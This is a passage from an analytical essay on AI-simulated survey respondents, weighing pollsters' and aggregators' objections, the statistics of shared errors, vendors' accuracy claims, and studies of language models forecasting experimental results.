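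Gelman is right about what the forecasters said in 2024, because they mentioned the possibility of a sweep in print. Weatherby and Recht have a better case about the impression polls give. *Aiming your gatling guns in the wrong direction* (2025), a later post on Gelman's blog, concedes that simple poll averages have an "illusory precision", which leads readers to demand more accuracy than polls can deliver in a close race.

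Weatherby and Recht's low opinion of ordinary polls makes the argument of their 2026 essay awkward. If polling was already useless punditry, replacing it with a cheaper, simulated kind would do no great harm. A company selling simulations could quote the earlier article in its marketing. Recht, at least, hasn't softened his view since. In October 2026 he wrote that surveys are becoming "more about what experts believe about society than what society actually is", and he called polls "infotainment".

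The same history also helps them in some ways. Nobody can accuse them of protecting the polling industry, and they have consistently complained that experts' assumptions are replacing what people say. If that is a fault in a heavily weighted poll, it is a worse one in a simulation with no new respondents.

Yet an argument that condemns both methods gives the public no reason to mind when one replaces the other. They should mind only if a poll that 3 percent of the people approached answer still reveals something about the public that a model can't supply. Gelman's view that polls are usually off by two or three points gives a reason to think it does, but calling polls "useless" does not. The 2026 essay is therefore more persuasive to a reader who agrees with Gelman about the 2024 polls than to one who agrees with Weatherby and Recht.

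## Pollsters and forecasters who refuse simulated respondents

Weatherby and Recht's objection to simulated polls is complicated by their view that ordinary polls are useless. People who collect, average and publish polls think polls work, and some of them objected to simulated ones before Weatherby and Recht did. In September 2025, half a year before the Axios story, Morris compared simulated polling to an Isaac Asimov story in which a computer interviews one representative citizen, infers everybody else's vote and names the winners (*AI can't replace polling*, 2025).

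G. Elliott Morris also writes for FiftyPlusOne, and he evidently wrote the policy by which the site refused simulated polls in late March 2026. The New York Times published Weatherby and Recht's essay on 6 April. Nate Silver's site, Silver Bulletin, published its own article around 11 April, and Pew's interview with Courtney Kennedy appeared on 12 May.

### A poll lets people speak

FiftyPlusOne gives two reasons for its refusal. The first is that it defines pollsters as those who interview people selected to represent a population, which would exclude simulations even if they were perfectly accurate. Its policy traces the idea to George Gallup, who wanted polls to "take the pulse of democracy", and to the political scientist Sidney Verba, who valued them for giving everyone an equal chance to take part. People with money and time are more likely to write to their representatives, but a random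 sample gives a night-shift cleaner the same chance of being heard as a party donor.

The policy acknowledges that AI may emulate human behaviour very accurately, perhaps soon. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Kennedy also accepts that AI may get better at imitating real answers, but she says that polls exist to give the public a voice, for instance by telling leaders what hardships people face. Similarly, officials who could perfectly predict a district's vote would still have no right to cancel the election there.

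The comparison with elections has limits. A poll of 1,001 people leaves out more than 99.99 percent of American adults, so someone else speaks for nearly everyone. If only 3 percent of the people approached take part, the equal chance of being included is mostly theoretical. But the person who answers is at least a fellow citizen who lives under the same laws and can complain about something the pollster hadn't thought of.

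The argument is strongest for published political polls and much weaker for a company testing a cereal slogan. Some people who build simulations make nearly the same distinction. James He, co-founder of the simulation company Artificial Societies, told Key that he had reservations about using such tools in political campaigns, because anyone who wants to be effective in a democracy "should speak to real people".

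### Why shared errors spoil an average

The second reason concerns FiftyPlusOne's main business, combining polls. An average of many polls is usually more accurate than a single poll because some of the errors cancel out. One sample may have too many Republicans by chance and another too few. Pollsters also differ in how they reach people, word questions and weight answers, so their mistakes are, in the policy's words, "not perfectly shared across firms".

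How much an average helps depends on how far the errors overlap. Suppose each of *k* polls has a typical error of *s* points, and the errors of any two polls have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Then:

typical error of the average = s × √( r + (1 − r) / k )

As *k* grows, the second term under the square root shrinks towards zero, but the first stays where it is. With a typical error of 4 points per poll, the formula gives these results for three invented correlations:

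| Correlation between errors | One poll | Average of 10 | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 points | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Polls of people don't belong in the top row, since they sometimes all miss in the same direction. FiftyPlusOne's claim is that simulations belong much nearer the bottom one. Their makers draw on similar public text, demographic assumptions and news, and sometimes on earlier polls. (If pollsters in turn began to rely on simulations, the policy warns, the two would feed each other and real opinion would get lost.)

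Adding more synthetic respondents doesn't correct a simulation's bias either. Suppose half the public supports a law, but a simulation with a 6-point bias puts support at 56 percent. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 4.4 points with 500 synthetic respondents and 0.4 points with 50,000. The apparent range narrows from 51.6–60.4 percent to 55.6–56.4 percent, but the bias is still 6 points, and the true figure of 50 percent is outside both ranges.

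The assumed bias of 6 points is near the low end of the errors found in an early test by Morris and Verasight. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people, unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) summarises the test, in which language models missed by 4 to 23 points on approval of Donald Trump and on which party people would vote for in congressional elections.

Suppose an aggregator has ten polls of 1,000 people each, which correctly average 50 percent, and adds the simulation with 50,000 synthetic respondents. If it weights by sample size alone, the simulation gets five sixths of the weight and pulls the average up to 55 percent. Real aggregators use more careful weights, but they still have to estimate how much information each new result contains. FiftyPlusOne says its models have no way to estimate this for a simulation.

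In *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?*, Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026) found evidence that different companies' models make similar errors. They had surveyed 420 software developers and designers in Silicon Valley about ethics and politics at work. As far as they knew, many of their 25 questions had never been asked in a survey before. Some answers were unexpected, such as that 74 percent of developers felt compelled to follow instructions that clashed with their values, and that self-described centrists cared least about ethical problems. The researchers then had five leading models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, generate data for the same survey. None reproduced the unexpected findings, and the models deviated from the human data in similar ways, which left the human data as the outlier.

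Anyone who checked one of those models against the other four would have found reassuring agreement. However, the study treats a single survey of 420 people as the truth, and its novel questions were probably harder to simulate than a familiar one about presidential approval.

Repeating a simulation is no better as a check. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes an experiment in which Steffen Jahn and three colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with both people and synthetic respondents. The best method of generating synthetic respondents passed 86 percent of the checks for consistency between waves, compared with 87 percent for people. But the average score for agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 under nearly all the synthetic conditions. FiftyPlusOne says it doesn't want this combination of low variance and high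 bias in a polling average.

One possible reply is that aggregators could estimate a simulation's bias and subtract it, as they already do for pollsters who lean towards one party. That would work as long as the bias held steady, but checking that would require new polls of people.

A better reply is that polls of people share errors too, so a simulation with different errors might improve the average. But the gain would be small even if the simulation's errors were unrelated to the polls'. If the polling average is typically off by 2.3 points and the simulation by 6.7, the ideal mix gives the simulation a weight of about 10 percent and reduces the typical error from 2.3 points to 2.2. A simulation that had learned from the same polls would help less. The gain would be larger if the simulation were about as accurate as the polls, so this part of FiftyPlusOne's case, unlike the democratic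 part, depends on how good simulations become.

### Why cheap predictions could make interviews more valuable

The Silver Bulletin article quotes two pollsters who doubt that simulations can do much beyond reproducing common toplines. Natalie Jackson, a vice president at the polling firm GQR Insights, gives the example of people in Arizona and Nevada who voted in 2024 both for Trump and for expanding abortion rights. John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, says "you're asking the machine to tell you what you already believe". He has heard that nobody in early experiments could get simulated respondents to be as racist, sexist or negative as real ones. These are impressions, not test results, but a chatbot trained to be polite could plausibly have this fault.

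Nate Silver, who edited the article, argues in an added comment that as AI makes statistical inference cheaper or better, collecting original data becomes comparatively more valuable. If every campaign can buy much the same simulation, none gains an advantage from it, but a campaign with interviews that no one else has can learn something its rivals don't know. His example is a young Black man who voted for Trump, the kind of voter pollsters struggle to reach. A model might make a reasonable guess at such a voter's views from past patterns, and Silver says his own forecasts do something closely related, but the model wouldn't detect a shift in the group's opinion.

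Detecting the shift through interviews would be expensive. A pollster may need about 190 members of the group in each of two surveys to be reasonably sure of a 10-point change between them. If the group made up 1 percent of voters, an ordinary random sample would need some 19,000 people to include that many. Silver advises going "the extra mile" to find these voters, then hiring analysts, perhaps assisted by an AI model, to work out what the answers mean for the campaign.

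Silver's argument assumes that inference and data are used together, so that cheaper inference makes interviews more valuable. If a simulation could replace interviews entirely, cheaper inference would reduce their value. Simulations may come close to replacing them for opinions that barely move, such as long-settled party loyalties. Silver's case is much stronger for opinions that are changing, which are usually the ones a campaign most wants to know about.

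### Where the refusal stops

FiftyPlusOne goes further than Weatherby and Recht by barring simulations from its election forecasts as well as its polling averages. Recht writes that if the aim is prediction, "there's nothing wrong with modeling", and that nobody needs to talk to people to predict an election. The democratic argument can't justify excluding simulations from forecasts, which aren't meant to give people a voice and already use information such as past election results. The exclusion can still be justified on statistical grounds, at least until simulations have a public record of predictions that shows how large their errors are and how closely those errors track the polls' errors.

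The site also refuses surveys that mix people with synthetic respondents. This rule makes sense for the Public Sentiment Institute's survey in March, which just added AI agents to the human sample. It is harder to defend for designs that use the human answers to correct the model's predictions, as in the formula Recht describes. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Key that researchers have a well-established framework for combining human and synthetic responses. With such a design, researchers can use the interviews to detect and remove much of the bias that worries FiftyPlusOne, though an aggregator has to apply one rule to many firms.

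Both sites exclude more than AI-simulated polls. FiftyPlusOne also excludes predictions "based purely on statistical models", and Silver Bulletin leaves out results from multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP). MRP applies a model to a large survey to estimate opinion in each state or district, including places where the pollster interviewed few people. Silver Bulletin considers it extremely misleading to present those estimates as if they came from original data in every district. Those who refuse simulated respondents can best answer the complaint that all polls are models now by drawing the same distinction. They accept a model that adjusts the answers of the people interviewed, but not one that supplies answers for people nobody interviewed.

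In June 2026 the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, wrote a similar distinction into its rules. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines respondents as human beings and states that words such as "poll" and "survey" should not describe data created through AI. Members may still run simulations if they identify them as simulations and explain how they generated the responses. The code applies AAPOR's standards to everyone in the field, but the association doesn't certify anyone's competence, and a group like Heartland Forward can still call its simulation a poll, as it did in August.

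Pew has a stricter rule for its own work. Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys", and that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion. The rule allows other uses of AI, such as writing computer code and sorting people's free-text answers into categories, and it allows Pew to test simulations. Two days after Deane's piece appeared, Pew published its own experiment with digital twins. Kennedy had said in May that Pew does such work only to learn from it.

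NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, states its position in the title *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. That position allows some use of simulation, which NORC is exploring. The programme of an August 2026 statistics conference, published by the American Statistical Association (2026), lists NORC's Leah Christian as co-author of a talk on combining synthetic respondents with randomly recruited human panels. Gallup is more openly interested in the method. It promises never to present simulated responses as human ones but sees a use for them in testing questions before people answer them.

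The organisations agree that nobody should pass off simulated answers as public opinion, but they don't all refuse to work with them. The campaign trade is split in the same way. Greenwood (2026) wrote in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* on 3 November, the day of the midterm elections, that synthetic respondents may offer some useful predictions but are fundamentally different from human beings.

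### What a rule against simulation cannot catch

A rule against AI respondents works only if pollsters are honest about where their answers come from, and even real interviews are no use if the pollster changes the answers. The Public Sentiment Institute got into trouble again in August over its polls of Florida's primary for governor. It admitted reassigning some respondents who chose Jay Collins to another candidate, James Fishback, because it found Collins's support, which was in the twenties, too high to believe. Fishback's campaign had paid the institute $1,575 in June. FiftyPlusOne called the change tantamount to falsifying data and banned the firm permanently.

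The respondents were right about Collins, who finished in the mid-20s while Fishback got 10 percent, according to Morris's newsletter, Strength In Numbers (2026). The episode supports the case for interviews better than most arguments for them do, because the analysts made the poll worse by replacing an answer they thought implausible with what they expected.

Wedgewood Polls did more damage. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that the firm first appeared in June and that its results entered the averages of the New York Times, FiftyPlusOne and others. On 20 October, it admitted fabricating data. *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026) explains that the site had vetted the firm before using its polls, reading its statement of methods and confirming that one of the two men behind it had worked in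 polling. Wedgewood never presented its numbers as a simulation. Aggregators immediately exclude a firm that admits to simulating its respondents, but they can take months to remove one that invents interviews and lies about them.

### How the press took up the essay

The general press mostly sided with Weatherby and Recht, and was sometimes harsher than they were. In a Futurism article with a headline about "Foolish Pollsters", Tangermann describes the practice as making up responses wholesale and calls the results "AI slop". But one of the studies he cites, from Northeastern University, recommends a hybrid approach in which AI helps design the research and human samples remain the standard.

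In Britain, Key quotes the essay's remark that silicon sampling is "suddenly everywhere" in a New Statesman article of 5 May. She also quotes Silver's comment and lets people who build simulations defend them. The headline is about why pollsters "are replacing people with bots", but most of the people she interviewed insisted that human research would never go away.

Both headlines blame pollsters in general for something that the technology start-up Aaru did and several of the best-known pollsters refuse to do. They have some basis, since the polling company YouGov bought Yabble, a maker of synthetic respondents, in 2024, and the research firm Savanta has launched a product called Virtual Personas. But a reader who saw only the headlines could easily conclude that ordinary polls no longer involve people. Pew Research Center seems to have had this worry in mind. Its *Q&A* (2026), which links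 to both the Times essay and Futurism, opens by acknowledging that recent news stories "may appear to spell doom for the polling industry", and Kennedy's first answer is that Pew interviews only real people.

### Do the refusers have a stake?

Pollsters and forecasters who refuse simulated respondents have an interest in surveys of real people. Pew's reputation depends on its panel. NORC sells access to its own panel, AmeriSpeak, and advertises in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble* that its staff have met half of the members in person. FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin need a steady supply of polls that readers trust, and FiftyPlusOne sells subscriptions to its data. Jackson and Hagner are pollsters, and Morris works with Verasight, which sells surveys of people.

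These interests are a good reason to check the refusers' evidence, but they don't make the argument wrong. Anyone can check the formula for averaging correlated errors. The evidence on how large and how widely shared the errors are deserves more suspicion, because whoever runs a test can choose questions that simulations handle badly. To guard against this, Verasight invited researchers from across the industry to submit their own questions for Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, then put them to 2,000 adults and a matched synthetic sample.

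Some of the financial interests of pollsters and forecasters who refuse simulated respondents favor using them. Interviews are a pollster's main expense, and a firm that could get equally good answers from a model would save most of that money. An aggregator would be able to cheaply get figures for the states and districts that nobody polls.

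## The case made by companies that sell simulated respondents

Pollsters who refuse to use simulated respondents are mostly thinking of published opinion polls. The companies that sell simulated respondents work mainly for businesses, which want to know whether customers will buy a drink or leave a bank. Aaru, the New York start-up behind the maternal health simulation, claims to predict what people will do better than the people themselves can. Ben Warner, co-founder of the London company Electric Twin, claims only that simulation is a different tool for a different job.

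### Speed, price and reach

EY's *How AI simulation accelerates growth in wealth and asset management* gives the fullest version of the sales pitch. In this October 2025 article, the consulting firm, an Aaru partner, advertises its own simulation service. EY promises findings in hours instead of months, from as many as 100,000 simulated people instead of 1,000 real ones. Simulated people don't tire of questions, and the client has no personal data to protect. Once the simulated population exists, EY can question it again after an election or a new tariff and project within 24 hours how investors will react.

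Simulation also keeps plans secret. Key points out that businesses already use synthetic audiences to test ideas they don't want leaked. An executive at the pharmacy chain CVS Health says on the website of Simile, a Californian simulation company, that his teams can now "fail safely in a controlled environment" rather than in front of customers.

The companies also promise access to people who rarely answer surveys. The Times of London uses Electric Twin for this, according to Digiday's *News UK turns The Times’ first-party data into synthetic audiences for advertisers*. The paper's commercial director, Caroline Tredget, says that wealthy readers and business leaders are short of time and hard to reach, so advertisers can question simulated ones. Before launching a parenting section, the marketing team also tested topics, names and designs on simulated readers.

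Simulated respondents do save time and money, but their ability to represent groups that seldom answer surveys is less certain. Companies have few real answers from these groups with which to build a simulation or check it. The Times is better placed than most clients because it can supply its own data about its 659,000 digital subscribers.

### Better than asking people, or a different tool

Silver Bulletin quotes Aaru co-founder Cameron Fink as saying that Aaru is faster and cheaper than traditional polling "and still more accurate". Another co-founder, Ned Koh, gave the reasoning at a conference in June 2026, according to the Fortune article *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients begs them to question* (Roytburg, 2026). "People lie," Koh said. He claimed that they understate how much they drink and that users of GLP-1 weight-loss drugs hide their use even from their families.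 In his view, companies that train their simulations on survey answers copy these lies, whereas Aaru trains on outcomes such as purchases and election results.

Aaru doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Weatherby and Recht's essay. The closest thing to a reply is Koh's argument that if people misreport themselves, a poll is a flawed summary of what they believe and do. He is right that intentions are a poor guide to behaviour, and a drinks company would do well to trust its sales records over a questionnaire. But purchase records don't show whether someone trusts nurses for advice on maternal health, and Aaru has sold topline results on that sort of question.

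Koh admits that Aaru tried to simulate Donald Trump and the central banker Jerome Powell and couldn't predict what they would do, even with decades of their public statements. This failure is only weak evidence against Aaru's main product, because individual oddities can cancel out in a group.

Warner told Silver Bulletin that people wrongly expect new tools either to work like the old ones or to replace them. He compared polling to a hammer and simulation to a saw. Asked whether other data would predict a vote more accurately than asking the voter, he said "I would probably say no", though he thought his system would be useful for modelling turnout. Weatherby and Recht's principle that a poll needs people is barely an objection to this position. The position is also easier to defend, since a simulation only has to improve on the guesswork a client would otherwise rely on.

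Electric Twin funded a study that Warner led with Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics. They surveyed 7,755 people through seven sampling services and compared the answers with those from Electric Twin's simulation. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* reports that AI-supported polling can produce results within the range of those from traditional platforms. In CMOtech UK, Muthukrishna describes the study as some of the first strong, large-scale evidence that simulated respondents can replace human ones.

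That depends on who the humans were, and none of the seven services that supplied them was a probability panel. Two were opt-in panels, one was the paid-task site Prolific, two were firms that pool several sources, and two were samples recruited from Facebook and Instagram. Results could differ materially from one service to another. If the seven services' estimates of support for a law ranged from 40 to 60 percent and the true figure was 45, a simulated result of 59 percent would fall within their range but be 14 points too high. The finding is good news for a business that would otherwise have bought one of those samples, but it doesn't show that the simulation matches the public.

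### Investors and customers

Koh, Fink and John Kessler founded Aaru in March 2024, when they were 19, 18 and 15. In December 2025 Redpoint Ventures led an investment round at a headline valuation of $1 billion, though some investors bought in at a lower price. Roytburg, citing TechCrunch, puts annual recurring revenue at under $10 million, so the headline valuation was more than 100 times revenue. Aaru has raised about $88 million in all. Its clients include EY, Accenture, the advertising group Interpublic, McDonald's and Bayer.

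Simile raised $100 million in one round in February 2026. Index Ventures led the round, and the other investors included the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy, according to Simile's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026). Tech.eu's *Electric Twin expands AI audience platform with $14M round* (2026) puts Electric Twin's total funding at $14 million, with Atomico leading the latest round and Marc Andreessen among the backers. The company's founders are Warner, a former chief data adviser to the prime minister, and Alex Cooper, a former director of Covid-19 testing at Downing Street, according to Research Live's *Electric Twin raises $10m in funding round*.

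Investors are betting on future sales, which don't require a simulation to be more accurate than a survey. The client list is slightly better evidence of accuracy, because Aaru invites prospective clients to test its model. "Do not trust our model," Koh tells them. They give Aaru an old survey without the results, which it then tries to reproduce. This is a sensible check for the client, but outsiders hear mostly about the clients who were satisfied and stayed.

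Koh also cites Spindrift, a sparkling water company that launched a still tea after working with Aaru. Spindrift evidently believed the simulation, but only sales of the tea can show whether the company was right to do so.

### How the systems work and what stays secret

Aaru assigns each simulated person an age, income, postcode and other traits. According to EY, it uses machine learning to identify which traits matter for a given question, drawing on censuses, sales and transaction records, social media and product reviews. Aaru also gives each simulated person the news that someone like them would be likely to see. Koh would not disclose the system's architecture or how it reduces partisan bias. EY writes that every simulated decision leaves "a traceable logic trail", but this doesn't help a newspaper reader who sees only the overall results.

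Electric Twin starts from a client's own data about its audience. It makes several predictions for each synthetic respondent, using different models and prompts, and averages them. As with a polling average, averaging reduces only the errors that the predictions don't share.

Simile builds digital twins of real people. SiliconANGLE's *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026) reports that its model took seven months to develop and learned from interviews with hundreds of people, transaction logs and scientific journals. Its chief executive, Joon Sung Park, says that it correctly forecast eight of ten analysts' questions in a simulated earnings call. Nobody can judge that score without knowing how close a forecast had to be to count, or how predictable the questions were. (Analysts usually ask about next quarter's sales.)

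### What the established research firms are doing

Gallup's partnership with Simile is a cautious research project so far. Marlar and Ritter explain in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of Gallup's probability panel have given in-depth interviews since the autumn of 2025. Each person's agent draws on the interview and ordinary survey answers, and Gallup compares the agents' answers to new questions with those of its panel. Gallup will not use simulated responses in its published population estimates.

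On its website, Simile calls the Gallup-based platform "empirically validated". Marlar and Ritter write that validation has started, and that the early results were close enough to justify more work, particularly on questions near the interview topics. Gallup has yet to establish how fast accuracy falls as questions move away from those topics, how well the agents reproduce subgroups, and how quickly they go out of date. Simile says it is building a model that predicts behaviour "in any situation".

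Ipsos, another large polling company, has partnered with Stanford University's Politics and Social Change Lab to build panels of digital twins and test them against real respondents. Silver Bulletin reported in April 2026 that the survey company Qualtrics was developing a synthetic panel too.

YouGov already offers a product called Parallax, built with a company called OriginalVoices. It creates digital twins of YouGov panel members, and real members then check the simulated results. YouGov warns that simulated answers alone "cannot be assigned a margin of error" and can't reliably track shifts in opinion. FiftyPlusOne keeps them out of its averages for a similar reason.

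Cynthia Vega of the research firm Kantar told Digiday about a different practice, "cohort boosting", which might expand a focus group of 50 real people into 500 synthetic ones. The synthetic respondents, like the AI agents in the Public Sentiment Institute's March survey, make the sample look more precise without adding any real person's answers.

### Interview-based agents and the 85 percent figure

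Simile's founders did the best-known research on simulating particular people before they started the company. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, race, region and other traits. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours. It followed a script by sociologists that covered people's life stories and their views on topics such as policing, and it made up its own follow-up questions.

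To create an agent, the researchers put one person's entire transcript into the prompt and told the model to answer as that person. The transcript contains the answers to some survey questions, and the model has to infer the others. If someone mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can guess that they have no supervisor at work.

The participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The agents matched a person's original answer 68.85 percent of the time. The people matched their own original answers 81.25 percent of the time. The 85 percent figure is the ratio of the two:

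normalised accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

So the agents got just over two-thirds of the answers right, not 85 percent. Random guessing would have got 27 percent right, and agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and ideology got roughly 58 percent right (a normalised accuracy of 0.71). The interview therefore added about 11 correct answers per 100.

The normalised accuracy of 0.85 also isn't a share of the best possible score, because a model can score above 1. Suppose someone says yes to a question 80 percent of the time and no the rest, depending on their mood. Two of their answers will agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts yes will be right 80 percent of the time, so its normalised accuracy will be 1.18 (0.80 / 0.68).

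The figure also measures accuracy for individuals, which doesn't guarantee an accurate overall result, as GPT-3's simulated votes for 2020 showed. If half of 1,000 people support a law and their agents give 690 correct answers, the 310 errors might cancel out and leave support at 50 percent. But if all 310 errors count opponents as supporters, the simulation shows 81 percent support.

Park and colleagues have since revised the paper, replacing the older GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and dropping 27 questions that resembled ones in the interview. The interview-based agents now score 69.4 percent, so a far more capable model made little difference. Agents built from a person's other survey answers did about as well, and combining surveys with interviews added about three points. In five economic games played for real money, no agent predicted people's choices better than guessing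 that everyone would make the average choice. The games are closer than the survey questions to the behaviour clients care about. Koh could fairly say that this is why Aaru trains on behaviour, but he would have to show that doing so works better.

The research supports Simile's general approach more than its product. The participants' consent doesn't allow commercial use, so Simile has to collect its own interviews. The researchers paid each person $60 for the interview and first round of surveys, or about $63,000 in all. They think the expense makes most sense when the same agents will serve many purposes. Shorter interviews might be enough, since discarding 80 percent of each transcript lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points. The 85 percent figure isn't evidence for Aaru, which says it builds its agents from records, not interviews.

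### Aaru's reconstruction of the EY wealth survey

Aaru's main published evidence comes from its work with EY. EY spent six months surveying 3,600 affluent investors in more than 30 markets for its 2025 study of wealth management. Aaru says that EY challenged it in August 2025 to recreate the results without seeing them, and that the simulation ran in a day.

The comparison covered 53 single-choice questions and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.90, which EY presents as "90%". Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the answers, so this doesn't mean that 90 percent of the answers matched. If a survey divides 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent among four options, and a simulation divides 35, 30, 20 and 15, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the most popular answer is 15 points too low and the average gap is 7.5 points. Aaru reports an average difference of 7.1 points per question.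 If the 3,600 investors had been a random sample, sampling error would account for less than 1 point of that.

EY argues that where the simulation and the survey disagreed, the simulation was closer to real behaviour. It gives two examples:

| Topic | Survey | Simulation | Outside figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heirs keeping their parents' financial adviser | 82% say they will | 43% | 20–30% do |
| Using a single financial provider | 69% prefer it | 37% | 33% of wealthy people have one adviser |

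The example of the heirs is fairly persuasive. People asked to imagine a parent's death may well overstate their loyalty, though the simulation was still at least 13 points too high. The other example compares a preference with a behaviour. Someone can want a single provider and still have three, so the survey's 69 percent may be accurate.

Aaru treats agreement with the survey as proof of accuracy, and disagreement as proof that its simulation predicts people's behaviour better than their survey answers do, so almost any result counts in its favour. A fair test would require deciding beforehand which questions to judge against the survey and which against behaviour.

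Aaru didn't predict anything in advance either. The figures on behaviour came from existing studies, which could have been in a language model's training data. EY (2025) had also published some of the survey's findings on 20 May, about three months before the simulation. Aaru says it didn't see the results until its run was complete, but it hasn't ruled out that some of them reached its models through public text. Silver Bulletin thought the EY report read more like an advertisement, and EY has a service to sell.

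### Warner's reply to failed academic tests

Several academic tests have found large errors in simulated answers. Warner replied, in his interview with Silver Bulletin, that a researcher's failure to make the method work doesn't mean that a company can't succeed with "a lot of investment, a lot of time, a lot of money". The logic is sound, and Silver Bulletin has some sympathy with it because academics' election forecasts are often worse than those of people with something at stake.

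The reply leaves open whether the companies' systems work. Warner showed Silver Bulletin a comparison in which Electric Twin reproduced survey results more accurately than the method from a recent academic paper. The comparison is relevant evidence, but it came from the company, and outperforming one weak method is little evidence of how accurate Electric Twin is. In their June 2026 experiments, Morris and colleagues narrowed the gap Warner relies on by copying popular industry approaches, and found that none could replace human respondents. However, they could copy only what the companies had made public.

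A public out-of-sample test would settle much of this without exposing trade secrets. An independent organisation would write new questions, and each company would submit its predictions before a probability panel answered them. The organisers would publish every result, alongside those of an ordinary chatbot with simple personas and a cheap opt-in survey. If Electric Twin clearly beat the chatbot on questions the company hadn't chosen, Warner would have shown that its additional methods improve the predictions.

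Something similar already exists for other populations. SimulacraBench's *Benchmarking AI's Ability to Augment Development Data* (2026) announces a competition to simulate hard-to-reach groups, scored against data from the United Nations' refugee and children's agencies and the World Bank. The data cover about 40,000 respondents in 14 countries and haven't been released, so entrants' models are unlikely to have been trained on the answers.

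Koh's stronger claim needs to be tested against behaviour. A company could ask 2,000 subscribers whether they will renew, have Aaru predict the renewal rate on the same day, and publish both figures before the subscriptions run out.

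## Researchers who favour simulation within limits

Academic researchers have already run tests similar to the one Aaru would need, using experiments instead of subscriptions. They have a model predict the result of an experiment on people, then compare the prediction with the actual result. The models have done well enough that some social scientists want to use simulation for certain tasks, as long as someone checks it against people's responses.

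### Predicting what an experiment will find

For *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. All were preregistered, meaning the experimenters had recorded their plans before seeing any data. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read an argument for a policy, others don't, and everyone answers the same question. The treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a representative sample of Americans in each group, then calculated the effect from the simulated answers in the same way.

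Across 469 effects, the predictions correlated strongly with the real results and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study with slightly different counts, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues put the correlation at 0.85, so the predictions accounted for about 72 percent (0.85 squared) of the variation between effects. GPT-4 can't simply have reproduced answers from its training data, because the correlation stayed high for studies not published or posted before that data ended.

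The model did less well on a second set of 15 megastudies, which each test many interventions at once, though it still matched pooled forecasts from experts. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study for The Conversation, writes that the model's predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones.

The model's overestimates matter little to a researcher who only wants to know which of two messages works better, but they can lead one who is planning an experiment to recruit too few people. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably takes about 400 people in each group, while a 5-point effect takes about 1,600. A researcher who expected 10 points and recruited 400 per group would detect a true effect of 5 points less than a third of the time. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed 53,298 forecasts of research results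 and found that human forecasters overestimate effects too. Bickley reports that Ashokkumar and colleagues got the best accuracy by combining the model's predictions with people's.

GPT-4 is an old model, and survey experiments are mostly about how people react to text. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used newer results from a wider range of studies. She selected trials that researchers had preregistered in two public archives and whose results first came out in 2026, after the models' training or knowledge cutoffs. Language models turned the preregistered plans into forecasting questions and answered them, producing forecasts for 889 effects in 39 papers, or 673 effects in 33 papers after screening.

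The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely outcomes spread. For a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, it is 50 percentage points, so the median error would be 2.7 points. Some of that error comes from chance variation in the trials' results. A trial with 1,000 people in each group has a standard error of about 0.045 standard deviations, so even a forecaster who knew the true effect would have a median error of about 0.03.

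A small error is unimpressive if the effects themselves are tiny, so Vivalt compared the models with a forecaster who always predicts no effect and whose error therefore equals the size of the effect. The models did substantially better. Their average error was 0.093, well above the median, because a minority of forecasts missed badly. The effects also come from only about 33 papers, and one unusual paper can contribute many of them.

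Vivalt's study supports AI forecasting more than silicon sampling, because she asked the models to predict the effects directly rather than play participants. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, which is due to open in December 2026 with $500,000 in prizes, could show which approach works better. Entrants may use any method to forecast the results of trials whose results haven't yet been reported, but must submit their forecasts by March 2027.

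### Why an effect is not a level

None of this shows that a model can estimate how many people trust nurses. Suppose 40 percent of adults support a new toll road, and 45 percent do after reading an argument for it, but a simulation puts the figures at 55 and 60 percent. Its estimates of public support are 15 points too high, but its estimate of the argument's effect, 5 points, is correct because subtracting one figure from the other removes the bias they share.

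Subtraction doesn't remove a bias that differs between the groups. If the simulated readers are too easily persuaded, the simulation might show 55 and 65 percent and double the effect, much as GPT-4 did. It could still rank several arguments correctly. Doubling every prediction or adding 15 points to each leaves a correlation unchanged, so a correlation doesn't reveal either kind of mistake.

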